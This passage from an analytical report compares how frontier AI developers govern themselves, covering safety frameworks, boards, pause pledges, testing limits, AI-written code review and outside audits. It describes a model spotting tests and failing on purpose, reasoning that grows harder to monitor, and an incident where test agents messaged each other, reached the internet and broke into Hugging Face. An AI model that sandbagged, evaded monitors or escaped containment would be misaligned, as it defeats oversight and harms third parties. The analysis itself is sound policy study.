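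Former employees, also unnamed, told the NDTV columnist that the company's view of existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, was hard to contradict when talking to other staff. Nolan's sources, by contrast, describe a shared belief that is weakening. Both accounts could be true in a company of this size, especially if the early staff agree with one another and new engineers think mainly about the product. Strong agreement about the risk would help a tester who reports a dangerous capability, but not one who thinks that Anthropic itself is making the world less safe.

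Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader, told DT Next that Anthropic would put safety ahead of profit when it had to choose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI rather than Anthropic, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Both comments are judgements about where the company is going, and neither shows how staff handle a particular warning.

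Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns, warning that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. NDTV reported that month that he had left before his shares vested. If so, he had a financial reason to stay, which makes his objection more credible. On the day of the offering, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful ones without human direction.

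An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. This doesn't answer Coxon's objection, because he thinks the development itself is the danger, and a company can make safer products while speeding up the race. But one resignation can't show what thousands of other employees believe, and people who leave in protest are more likely to talk to journalists than people who are content.

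In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that competition, senior departures or very fast growth could pull it away from its mission and damage its culture, according to Newmoney. Companies list a wide range of possible risks in such documents, so the warning isn't evidence that the damage has happened. All seven of Anthropic's founders are still at the company, so senior departures have been less of a problem than at OpenAI. Growth is harder to avoid. If a company doubles its staff in a year, half of its employees at the end of that year are new, and they may have learned its habits from other newcomers.

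Employees' wealth may matter as much as their number. NPR reports that staff hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average. If that estimate includes the founders' stakes of more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and soon fell towards $1 trillion, so staff have already seen how much they can lose even when no safety decision is involved. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, expects the money to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its culture as "low-ego" and "truth-seeking".

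Wealth can also make people more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. An engineer with $17 million in shares could have sold about $1.7 million worth before tax, enough to resign over an ignored warning without worrying about her next job. But she would still have 90% of her shares, and a delay she asked for could lower their price.

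## Whether companies with similar technology govern themselves alike

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a body that ordinary shareholders don't control chooses most of the directors. If the technology had produced this arrangement, other companies that train similar models should have something like it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable from one another", and developers train and run them in much the same way. The chips vary more, since Google designs its own and American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy.

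| Developer | Main source of money | Who controls the board | Model weights | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Main models closed, some smaller ones open | Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic | Investors and customers | A trust elects four directors; the founders effectively choose three | Closed | Responsible Scaling Policy |
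| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, mostly from advertising | Alphabet, whose founders hold most of the votes | Gemini closed, smaller Gemma models open | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | Advertising | Mark Zuckerberg, through founder shares | Muse Spark closed, Muse Glimmer open | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner since February 2026 | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Latest models closed, some older ones open | Risk Management Framework |
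| Z.ai (China) | Stock-market investors and customers | Shareholders | Open | None published |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture capital | Not public | No public model by late 2025 | None known |

The five large American developers all have a safety framework and keep all or most of their main models closed. Their boards differ far more. Two of the boards answer to a charity or a trust, while the other three companies ultimately answer to founders with special voting power or a controlling stake. The technology is evidently compatible with all of these arrangements.

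xAI and OpenAI even moved in opposite directions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company and became a benefit corporation, with a public purpose in its charter, a month later. It quietly gave up that status in May 2024, but still claimed it in court a year later, during a lawsuit against OpenAI. In the month of the change xAI also announced that it had raised $6 billion, which would fit the view that investors dislike public purposes. But Anthropic kept the equivalent status in Delaware through much larger funding rounds, and OpenAI adopted it in 2025. xAI needed only to amend its charter, whereas OpenAI, which had started as a charity, had to negotiate with two attorneys general.

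When Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they tried to avoid commercial pressure by announcing that they would sell no product before a safe superintelligence. Investors had given the company about $3 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. So some investors will fund a company that expects no revenue for years, although $3 billion would cover the costs of Alder, the invented developer, for only about five weeks. Safe Superintelligence has published little about who could overrule its founders, so outsiders have to trust them, much as they have to trust the founders of Meta and xAI.

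### What the companies have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are derived from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and they cover finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and governance. Each framework received between 0 and 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise earned more than a phrase like "we may consider".

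The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, uses a broader method. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June, including companies' policies and survey answers, test results and news reports. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages the grades.

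| Developer | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | Framework, risk culture | Index, overall | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 63% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 20% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 12% | C | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 3% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 58% | F | F |
| Z.ai | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | D- | F |

The first three columns of scores come from Stelling and colleagues and the last two from the Future of Life Institute. Neither source covers Safe Superintelligence. The framework scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. Anthropic's framework score predates version 3.0 of its policy.

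The five frontier developers have very similar models, but their governance scores range widely, from 12% to 49%. A company that combined the best governance provisions of all five would score just over 61% under Stelling and colleagues' weights. A direct rival's framework already includes much of what Google DeepMind's lacks, so it is hard to argue that the technology rules it out. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that low scores could reflect companies' choices rather than fundamental constraints.

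Companies have less to gain from copying each other on risk analysis than on governance. A company that took the best governance provisions from all 12 frameworks would score 75% in that area, but doing the same for risk analysis would give only 39%. Any company can set up a risk committee, because banks and airlines have had them for a long time. Nobody yet has a good way to state how likely a model is to cause a disaster, so the state of the science does seem to limit what any framework can promise on risk analysis.

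Written promises may also be easier to make for companies outside the frontier five, which may face less pressure to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside this group. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its risk committee of senior managers, while Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on that criterion. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

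### When conduct differs from the documents

xAI's 58% for risk culture is the oddest number in the table. The score averages three criteria. xAI received 50% for stating that it takes safety seriously, 50% largely for a line about possibly surveying employees on future developments in AI, and 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers. None of this required the raters to find out what it was like to work there.

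xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on the model. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded limits in an earlier draft of the framework, and xAI left those limits out of the final version, published a month after the release. It also changed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards into something it "may" do. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

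Google DeepMind's safety framework got 0% for encouraging staff to speak up, because it doesn't mention the subject, while Anthropic's got 90%. But when the Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies using codes of conduct and survey answers, Google got 5.6 out of 10 and Anthropic got 5.7. Anyone who judged the two cultures from their safety frameworks would see a huge difference, much of which comes from which document each company used to address speaking up.

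Meta scored a respectable 4.7 for its whistleblowing policy, yet it has obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Her book is not about AI safety, but an engineer at Meta who wanted to report a dangerous test result would probably consider her case as well as the written policy.

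The index has weaknesses too. The institute can't verify most of what companies tell it, and admits its focus on what it can observe may undervalue safety culture. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with a policy rather than for being careless. Companies also lose marks for refusing to answer the institute's survey.

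Grades have moved in different directions. In the previous edition, Cumming (2025) reported a widening gap between the top companies and the rest in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. By July 2026, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+. The institute added two indicators and an expert in the meantime, so a one-step change in grade is weak evidence. Still, if shared technology were driving governance, one would expect the grades to move together more.

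### A promise that four companies weakened

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This is the best evidence in the comparison for the economic view. Cohen's account implies that companies will drop expensive rules before cheap ones, and a unilateral pause is about the most expensive rule a developer can have.

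Competition is a better explanation than a shortage of money, which can't be the common cause because Google and Meta could pay for a pause out of their advertising profits. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. That September, Google DeepMind's framework began to allow the company to justify a release partly by how little risk it added to that of competitors' models. In February 2026, Anthropic made its pledge depend on its lead over rivals.

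The dates are also consistent with institutional isomorphism, since each company could point to the one before it. If each company independently had an even chance of weakening its pledge, all four would do so only one time in 16, so the fact that they all did would suggest a common pressure. But if three of them were following the first, there is only one independent decision to explain. Internal records of what managers feared would help distinguish common pressure from imitation, as would a company that kept its pledge and then lost customers.

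Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. The erosion is uneven, though, since over the same period OpenAI's non-profit kept its control and Anthropic's trust gained its majority on the board. A company can change a safety framework quickly, but to change these governance structures it needs the consent of people who benefit from them.

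Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies gave up their bans on military uses of their models. Competition may again be part of the reason, but they also shared a powerful potential customer, the American government.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders had much the same worries about powerful AI as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they sold their company to Google in 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started it in London in 2010. Hal Hodson reported in 1843 magazine in 2019 that the two companies had signed an agreement before the sale that would put an ethics board in control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built.

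The founders then sought a separate legal structure. Parmy Olson described the talks in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, citing unnamed people familiar with them. DeepMind's leaders had discussed greater autonomy with staff as early as 2015. They believed that no single company should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build, and they considered a legal form that non-profit groups use. They hired an outside lawyer, and staff drafted rules to keep the technology out of autonomous weapons and surveillance. At one point the leaders proposed a partial spin-out.

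Google wanted to keep the laboratory it was funding. According to Olson's sources, the proposed structure made no financial sense for Alphabet, given what it had already invested in DeepMind and its willingness to keep funding it. DeepMind had lost £477 million before tax in 2019, and its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

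Money kept DeepMind from leaving Alphabet. It would have needed someone else to provide hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and Alphabet owned the models, the chips and the company. Alphabet therefore had both the legal right to decide and the practical power, whereas at OpenAI in 2023 the board had the legal right but staff and Microsoft had most of the practical power.

But money doesn't explain why Google refused to let DeepMind be independent. Google later put billions of dollars into Anthropic, which was also building similar technology at great expense, and accepted that company's independence by taking shares with no ordinary votes. The main difference was the two companies' bargaining position. Anthropic could offer its shares to Amazon instead, while DeepMind had already sold itself to Google. It probably also helped that Google had its own laboratory by then and could treat Anthropic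 as an investment and a customer for its chips.

The founders' decision to sell in 2014 therefore had lasting effects. The Future of Life Institute still can't tell which body inside Google could halt a release independently of the executives. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which is one reason for its low governance score. Sutskever faced a similar choice in 2025, when Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence. He refused, and his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta soon afterwards.

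### Why Meta opened, closed and reopened its models

For several years Meta was the best-known American company to publish the weights of its leading models, the Llama series. Zuckerberg defended this policy in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing that open models were safer and would spread power more widely. He added that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's closed system, as Meta's apps had depended on Apple's phones.

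Either profit or a belief in openness could have led Alder to publish its model's weights. Suppose that outside programmers improve the open model and save the company $1 billion a year, while selling access would bring in $0.3 billion. Managers who cared nothing about openness would still publish the weights, because doing so is more profitable. If the next model could earn $5 billion from customers, those managers would keep its weights private, and only managers who believed in openness would publish them.

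Meta released Muse Spark, its next major line of models, in April 2026 and kept the weights closed. Its main business was still advertising, Zuckerberg still had a majority of the votes, and companies still trained models the same way. But Meta's competitive position had changed. Llama 4 had disappointed many users in 2025, and Meta had then spent heavily on a new team under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. After spending so much to catch up, Meta had more to lose by giving the result to its rivals.

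Safety is another possible explanation. Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that more powerful AI would require Meta to be careful about what it released openly. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Meta also published a more detailed safety framework and gave outside evaluators early access to versions of Muse Spark. The concern seems to be more than an excuse, though it appeared at the same time as the commercial reason.

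Hindustan Times reported that Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August 2026. Zuckerberg used the occasion to call for lower American barriers to open models. The release shows that Meta had not turned against openness altogether. It doesn't show that belief drives the policy, because a company can gain from an open model that attracts programmers while it keeps a more valuable one closed. Google and OpenAI also publish some models and hold back their main ones, and xAI has published older versions of Grok after replacing them.

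So far, the business model predicts Meta's choices better than belief does, since the company was most open when openness cost it least. A harder test of belief would be whether Meta publishes its best model when customers are willing to pay for it. If Meta had no prospect of selling a model but withheld it because tests showed it was dangerous, that would be good evidence for the safety explanation. Whatever the motive, nobody at Meta could have stopped Zuckerberg from changing the policy, whereas the trust at Anthropic might be able to stop such a change there.

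### Chinese developers

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba get their money in different ways. Z.ai has sold shares on the stock market, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba has a large online retail business. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that all three publish model weights and none had a published safety framework or a public whistleblowing policy. According to Stelling and colleagues, Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise.

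Chinese law may explain the resemblance. Providers of AI services must remove unlawful content, retrain models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities, so they may see less point in writing their own policies. The institute's reviewers think the ratings mostly reflect these rules rather than the companies' own initiative, and one called deference to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. But companies without a written policy may still take precautions. Z.ai reported some means of responding to incidents, and Alibaba has safety staff on both its model and security teams.

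Mistral, a French developer, complicates the legal explanation. It too publishes weights, signed the Seoul commitments and, according to the institute, has no published framework. It ranked last of the nine companies. Perhaps developers somewhat behind the frontier see less need for a framework, or perhaps companies that publish weights find it awkward to promise safeguards that any user can remove. Three Chinese companies and one French one are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

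### How much seven companies can prove

The American companies' governance scores are also the opposite of what one would expect if spare profits allowed companies to restrain themselves. Stelling and colleagues score Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the three developers that depended on outside investors in 2025, above Google DeepMind and Meta. But if the five scores were unrelated to funding, those three would still take the top three places one time in ten.

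Those three companies are also the youngest. A new company may have to publish promises to win trust that Google thinks it already has, and age would then explain the ranking just as well as funding does. The pattern also does not hold in the Future of Life Institute's governance grades, where xAI falls below both Google DeepMind and Meta.

Founders are another possible cause, but they aren't independent across companies either. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. Sorting companies into just two groups on each of four factors (founders, age, revenue and country) would give 16 combinations. Seven companies can fill at most seven of these, and no statistical method can recover what would have happened in the rest.

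A single exception refutes the strongest claim, that frontier AI rules out a certain kind of governance, so the number of companies matters less for that claim. Anthropic has stayed at the frontier with a trust that elects most of its board, although that majority is recent. Showing that such a trust puts a company at a disadvantage, or that circumstances discourage companies from adopting one, would require comparing otherwise similar companies. Google's dealings with DeepMind and Anthropic come fairly close, since the investor was the same. A more useful case would be an American developer whose founders had little interest in AI risk but gave a trust real power, perhaps because customers demanded it, but none of the seven companies fits that description.

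## Whether models can be checked well enough to enforce safety rules

All five large American developers have a safety framework that relies on tests. A board with full legal power to delay a model can't use that power well if nobody can tell it what the model can do. This limit would come from the technology rather than from rivals or investors.

### From a test to a safeguard

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer, doesn't want to release a model that could help a novice break into a hospital's computers. Its framework might work like this:

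1. Alder describes the danger in words, as a model that lets an untrained person break into a typical hospital network.
2. Staff build 50 practice networks and decide that a model has crossed the threshold if it breaks into 20 of them, or 40%.
3. They run the model on all 50 networks and count its successes.
4. If the score is 40% or more, Alder must add safeguards before release, such as filters that block requests for attacks and better protection against theft of the weights.

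The second step takes judgement, because the danger is to real hospitals, while the count covers practice networks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom said of AI that automates AI research, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. But if the threshold is vague, managers can always argue that a model hasn't reached it.

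Tests also can't measure abilities far beyond what their hardest tasks require. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks. METR's estimate for its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. If Alder's framework required extra safeguards at 40 hours, METR could not use its existing tasks to distinguish a model at 20 hours from one at 60. If task length kept doubling about every four months, as Anthropic reports, models would go from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months.

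METR can write longer tasks, but people have to do them first to find out how long they take. If one person did each of 50 new 40-hour tasks, the work would take 2,000 hours. Twenty people could finish it in under three weeks, and a company that spends billions on chips can easily afford to pay them. Money helps less with a task that takes three months, because nobody can time it in less than three months, and by then the company may have a newer model.

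Some models can recognise that they are being tested, which makes a low score harder to interpret. Suppose that Alder's model could break into half of the 50 practice networks, well above the threshold. If it recognises 30 of them as tests, deliberately fails those, and breaks into 10 of the other 20, its score falls to 20% and Alder would release it without the safeguards. More realistic tests would help, but staff can't easily find out how often the model recognises a test.

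Developers can check a model by reading its written reasoning, the intermediate steps it produces before it answers or acts, and they also use other models to monitor this text for signs of a harmful plan. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor. Even a modest decline can matter. If the number of harmful plans a monitor catches falls from 95 in every 100 to 80, for example, four times as many get through. A developer could choose a somewhat weaker model whose reasoning people can follow, but customers who see only the answers would have little reason to pay for it.

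All three weaknesses make a threshold less likely to trigger. Under the usual rule, a company can release a model unless a test finds a danger, so it holds back fewer models when its tests are worse. A developer can reverse this by adding the safeguards whenever it can't rule the danger out. It would lose some sales and face some delays, but it wouldn't need better tests.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

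Staff can also check the work that goes into a model, especially the code. Programmers have long expected a colleague to read each change before it joins the shared code. At a frontier developer, this code includes the programs that run safety tests and monitor the company's agents, where a mistake could make a dangerous model look harmless.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But it is still a fair guide to the burden on reviewers, who have to read every line.

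Anthropic now has Claude review proposed code changes before they merge. The company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which skilled engineers had missed. Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not keep up with Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it already has.

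Some staff at AI companies say they are losing track of their own work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code now. They also point out that when Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task, a person must supervise the work and approve the result but doesn't have to understand it.

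The most detailed evidence on review comes from a company that is not a frontier AI developer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured as code changes merged per engineer per month. The firm gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The main estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, 113 of whom never used the AI tools.

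Early users of AI were already more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. He and his coauthors compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If one developer went from 20 changes a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, they would attribute about four of the six extra changes to AI.

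Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. It barely changed when the officer announced the target. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The preferred estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026, with the rest of the increase due to company-wide trends. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and some other methods gave smaller estimates.

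The number of changes proposed at the firm grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The table applies the study's rounded percentages to a firm that starts with 100 changes a month.

| Human review of a proposed change | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Changes before (of 100) | Changes after (of 310) |
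|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes with a written comment rose by two-thirds, so the reviewers hadn't simply stopped caring. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Automated reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%.

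The norm seems to have weakened for all code, including code that people wrote themselves. The study found that changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, after allowing for author, month and size. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source projects from 224 organisations, where human comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026 by 64% on changes with signs of AI use and by 54% on changes without them. The second group probably includes some undetected AI-written code. Still, an engineer who joined such a project in 2026 would see colleagues approving long changes with few comments, and might take that as normal.

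Quality at the software firm did not visibly decline. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review was unnecessary, but these measures would miss a rare and serious fault. If one change in 50,000 quietly switched off a safety monitor, the study's 196,212 changes would include about four such changes, too few to noticeably affect the reversal rate.

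Reviewers may also become worse at spotting such a fault. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI assistance while learning a new programming library impaired developers' ability to read and debug code. A company that relies on AI for most of its code could therefore have more code to review and fewer people who can review it well.

AI meant that keeping the old standard of review took more work, but the firm's managers also chose to set a target for merged changes and none for the quality of review, and not to add reviewers as fast as output grew. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review as well, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reader. Alder could require two people to read any change to its safety tests and monitors. If these make up 5% of 3,000 changes a month, the two people would need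 to read 150 changes carefully, which is practical even if reading all 3,000 that way is not.

### Compute for safety research

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, or making it pursue the goals people intend. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this work, which OpenAI had since dissolved, never received close to that share, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. The pledge had no enforcement mechanism, and outsiders could not see how the company divided its chips.

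A company could keep such a pledge and still end up devoting only a small share of its chips to safety. Suppose Alder has secured 10,000 chips and promises 20% of them, or 2,000, to safety research. If its supply doubles every year, it will have 160,000 chips four years later, and the promised 2,000 will be only 1.25% of the total.

A percentage of current compute would avoid this problem, but someone would have to measure it. According to Gan, Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute, based on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026. The company's prospectus says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Outsiders have even less information. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, found that the safety share of Anthropic's publications had fallen steadily, but acknowledged that this may be because other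 teams had started to publish more.

Gan models whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research if a regulator wants more safety research. The model covers 18 months of rapid progress, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. In the model, the danger of permanently losing human control rises as AI becomes more capable, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

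Under the model's assumptions, half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated chips, for instance because staff learn from AI models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute used for safety research, so doubling that research from 5% to 10% of total compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance to 40%, another judgement from that example. The results follow from these judgements and are not forecasts.

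If safety's share of compute rises from 5% to 14.8%, and all of the increase comes from customers' share, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers it to about 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. If the chance starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of danger, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free once the research is finished. If customers could use all of those chips at once, they lose a lot by waiting, and in Gan's main case the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If they couldn't, some should come from capability research too. When capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it is the better source however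 many of the freed chips customers could use. Anthropic may be above 64%, since paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. But the rest also includes safety research and free users, so capability research could still take less than 64%.

The regulator in this model can see what each chip is doing and enforce the split, and the company has no aims of its own. A real company could meet a 15% safety target by relabelling existing work. If Alder uses 5% of its compute for safety and another 10% to make its products more reliable, it could reclassify that 10% as safety and meet the target without changing how it uses its chips.

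Some work serves both safety and capability, as training on human feedback did when it became a product feature. Gan tests how much risk it adds if the regulator must divide compute between the two before knowing how safety research works. When safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. When it might, not knowing can add as much as 5.9 points at the model's main budget, because the regulator can no longer tell how much safety research it can allow. A compute quota therefore still has the measurement problem, because someone has to decide what counts as safety.

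### Rules that depend less on tests

When tests can't measure a model's abilities well, some kinds of governance become less useful, but a company or regulator can still check people, records and safeguards.

**Outside audits.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors interview staff and see confidential material, including governance records and the allocation of compute. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the best that current practice offers, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

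An auditor can answer many questions without a capability test, such as whether a filter was switched on, whether the directors saw a warning before they approved a release, and who had access to the model's weights. But if the directors approved the release because of a misleading test, an auditor who checks only the paperwork could still find that everyone followed the rules.

When a company's safety tests are weak, outside reviewers can point out the flaws, as METR (2026) did in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents and its questions weren't detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR added that the report overlooked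 the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had since suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Much of this evidence appeared after the model's release, so the review improved the argument but could not have given a board the same confidence on launch day. The review also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company answered more than two dozen questions, and its report relied substantially on evidence that the public can't see.

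A **safety case** is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the developer. If Alder's tests find nothing but are too weak to show that its model is safe, Alder can release the model under a threshold rule but has to wait under a rule that requires a safety case.

A safety case still depends on measurement, but Alder can choose what to measure. If it can't show that an agent would never try to steal data, it might instead show that the agent has no connection to the outside world and that a person checks every file that leaves. Researchers call such methods AI control, because they aim to keep people safe even from a model that is working against them. Bodkin and colleagues say that researchers have described how to build a safety case on control methods, but that nobody has yet demonstrated one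 for a powerful model that might be misaligned. Someone also has to be able to reject a weak safety case, or a company can publish one and release the model anyway.

Rules on releasing models don't cover a company's internal use of them, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that some recent serious incidents involved models that were not yet public. They describe a proposal that would make a company wait a fixed time before using a new model for AI research.

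An inspector can check such a waiting period with a calendar and reliable records of who used the model, without knowing how capable it is. Suppose Alder's new model would make its research 20% faster. A 60-day wait would set the company back by about 12 days of work at its old pace. But a harmless model has to wait as long as a dangerous one, and the delay achieves little if staff learn nothing during it. Another proposal, a cap on the compute a company may use for capability research, is harder to enforce because inspectors would again have to classify each chip's work.

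OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Bodkin and colleagues want such evaluators to test whether staff understand what they have built. The evaluators would choose a piece of work, such as a new training method, and call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Staff would have to explain the design, results and possible failures without using AI to produce their answers. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop any release that depended on the work until they could.

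Evaluators would check only a sample of projects, so the cost could stay modest. If staff don't understand a quarter of their projects, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If the share is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The method is therefore good at detecting a general decline in understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous project, unless evaluators have another reason to check it.

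These audits test people rather than models, so a model can't defeat them by recognising a test. The results still depend on an examiner's judgement, as they do in licensing exams for nuclear plant operators. But plant operators learn a system that engineers understand well, whereas nobody in the AI industry can reliably explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, so Bodkin and colleagues don't expect AI staff to do so. Staff could pass by explaining exactly how they trained a model and still not know what it will do. No frontier developer has tried these audits yet, and the proposed first trial would not give evaluators the power to stop anything.

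## Whether companies can slow down and law can change their incentives

A company that can't show its model is safe can still wait. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their models broke out of test environments, and their experience offers some evidence about what a company loses by waiting.

The four views predict different behaviour. If economic structure determines what companies do, those that need outside money should choose pauses that cost little and do not reduce sales. If competition determines it, a company that stops alone should fall behind, or restart quickly for fear of falling behind. If the technology requires a particular kind of organisation, companies with different owners should react similarly to the same danger. If the choices of people and institutions determine it, similar companies should sometimes react differently, and staff or lawmakers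 should be able to change what companies do.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents left messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their tests. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

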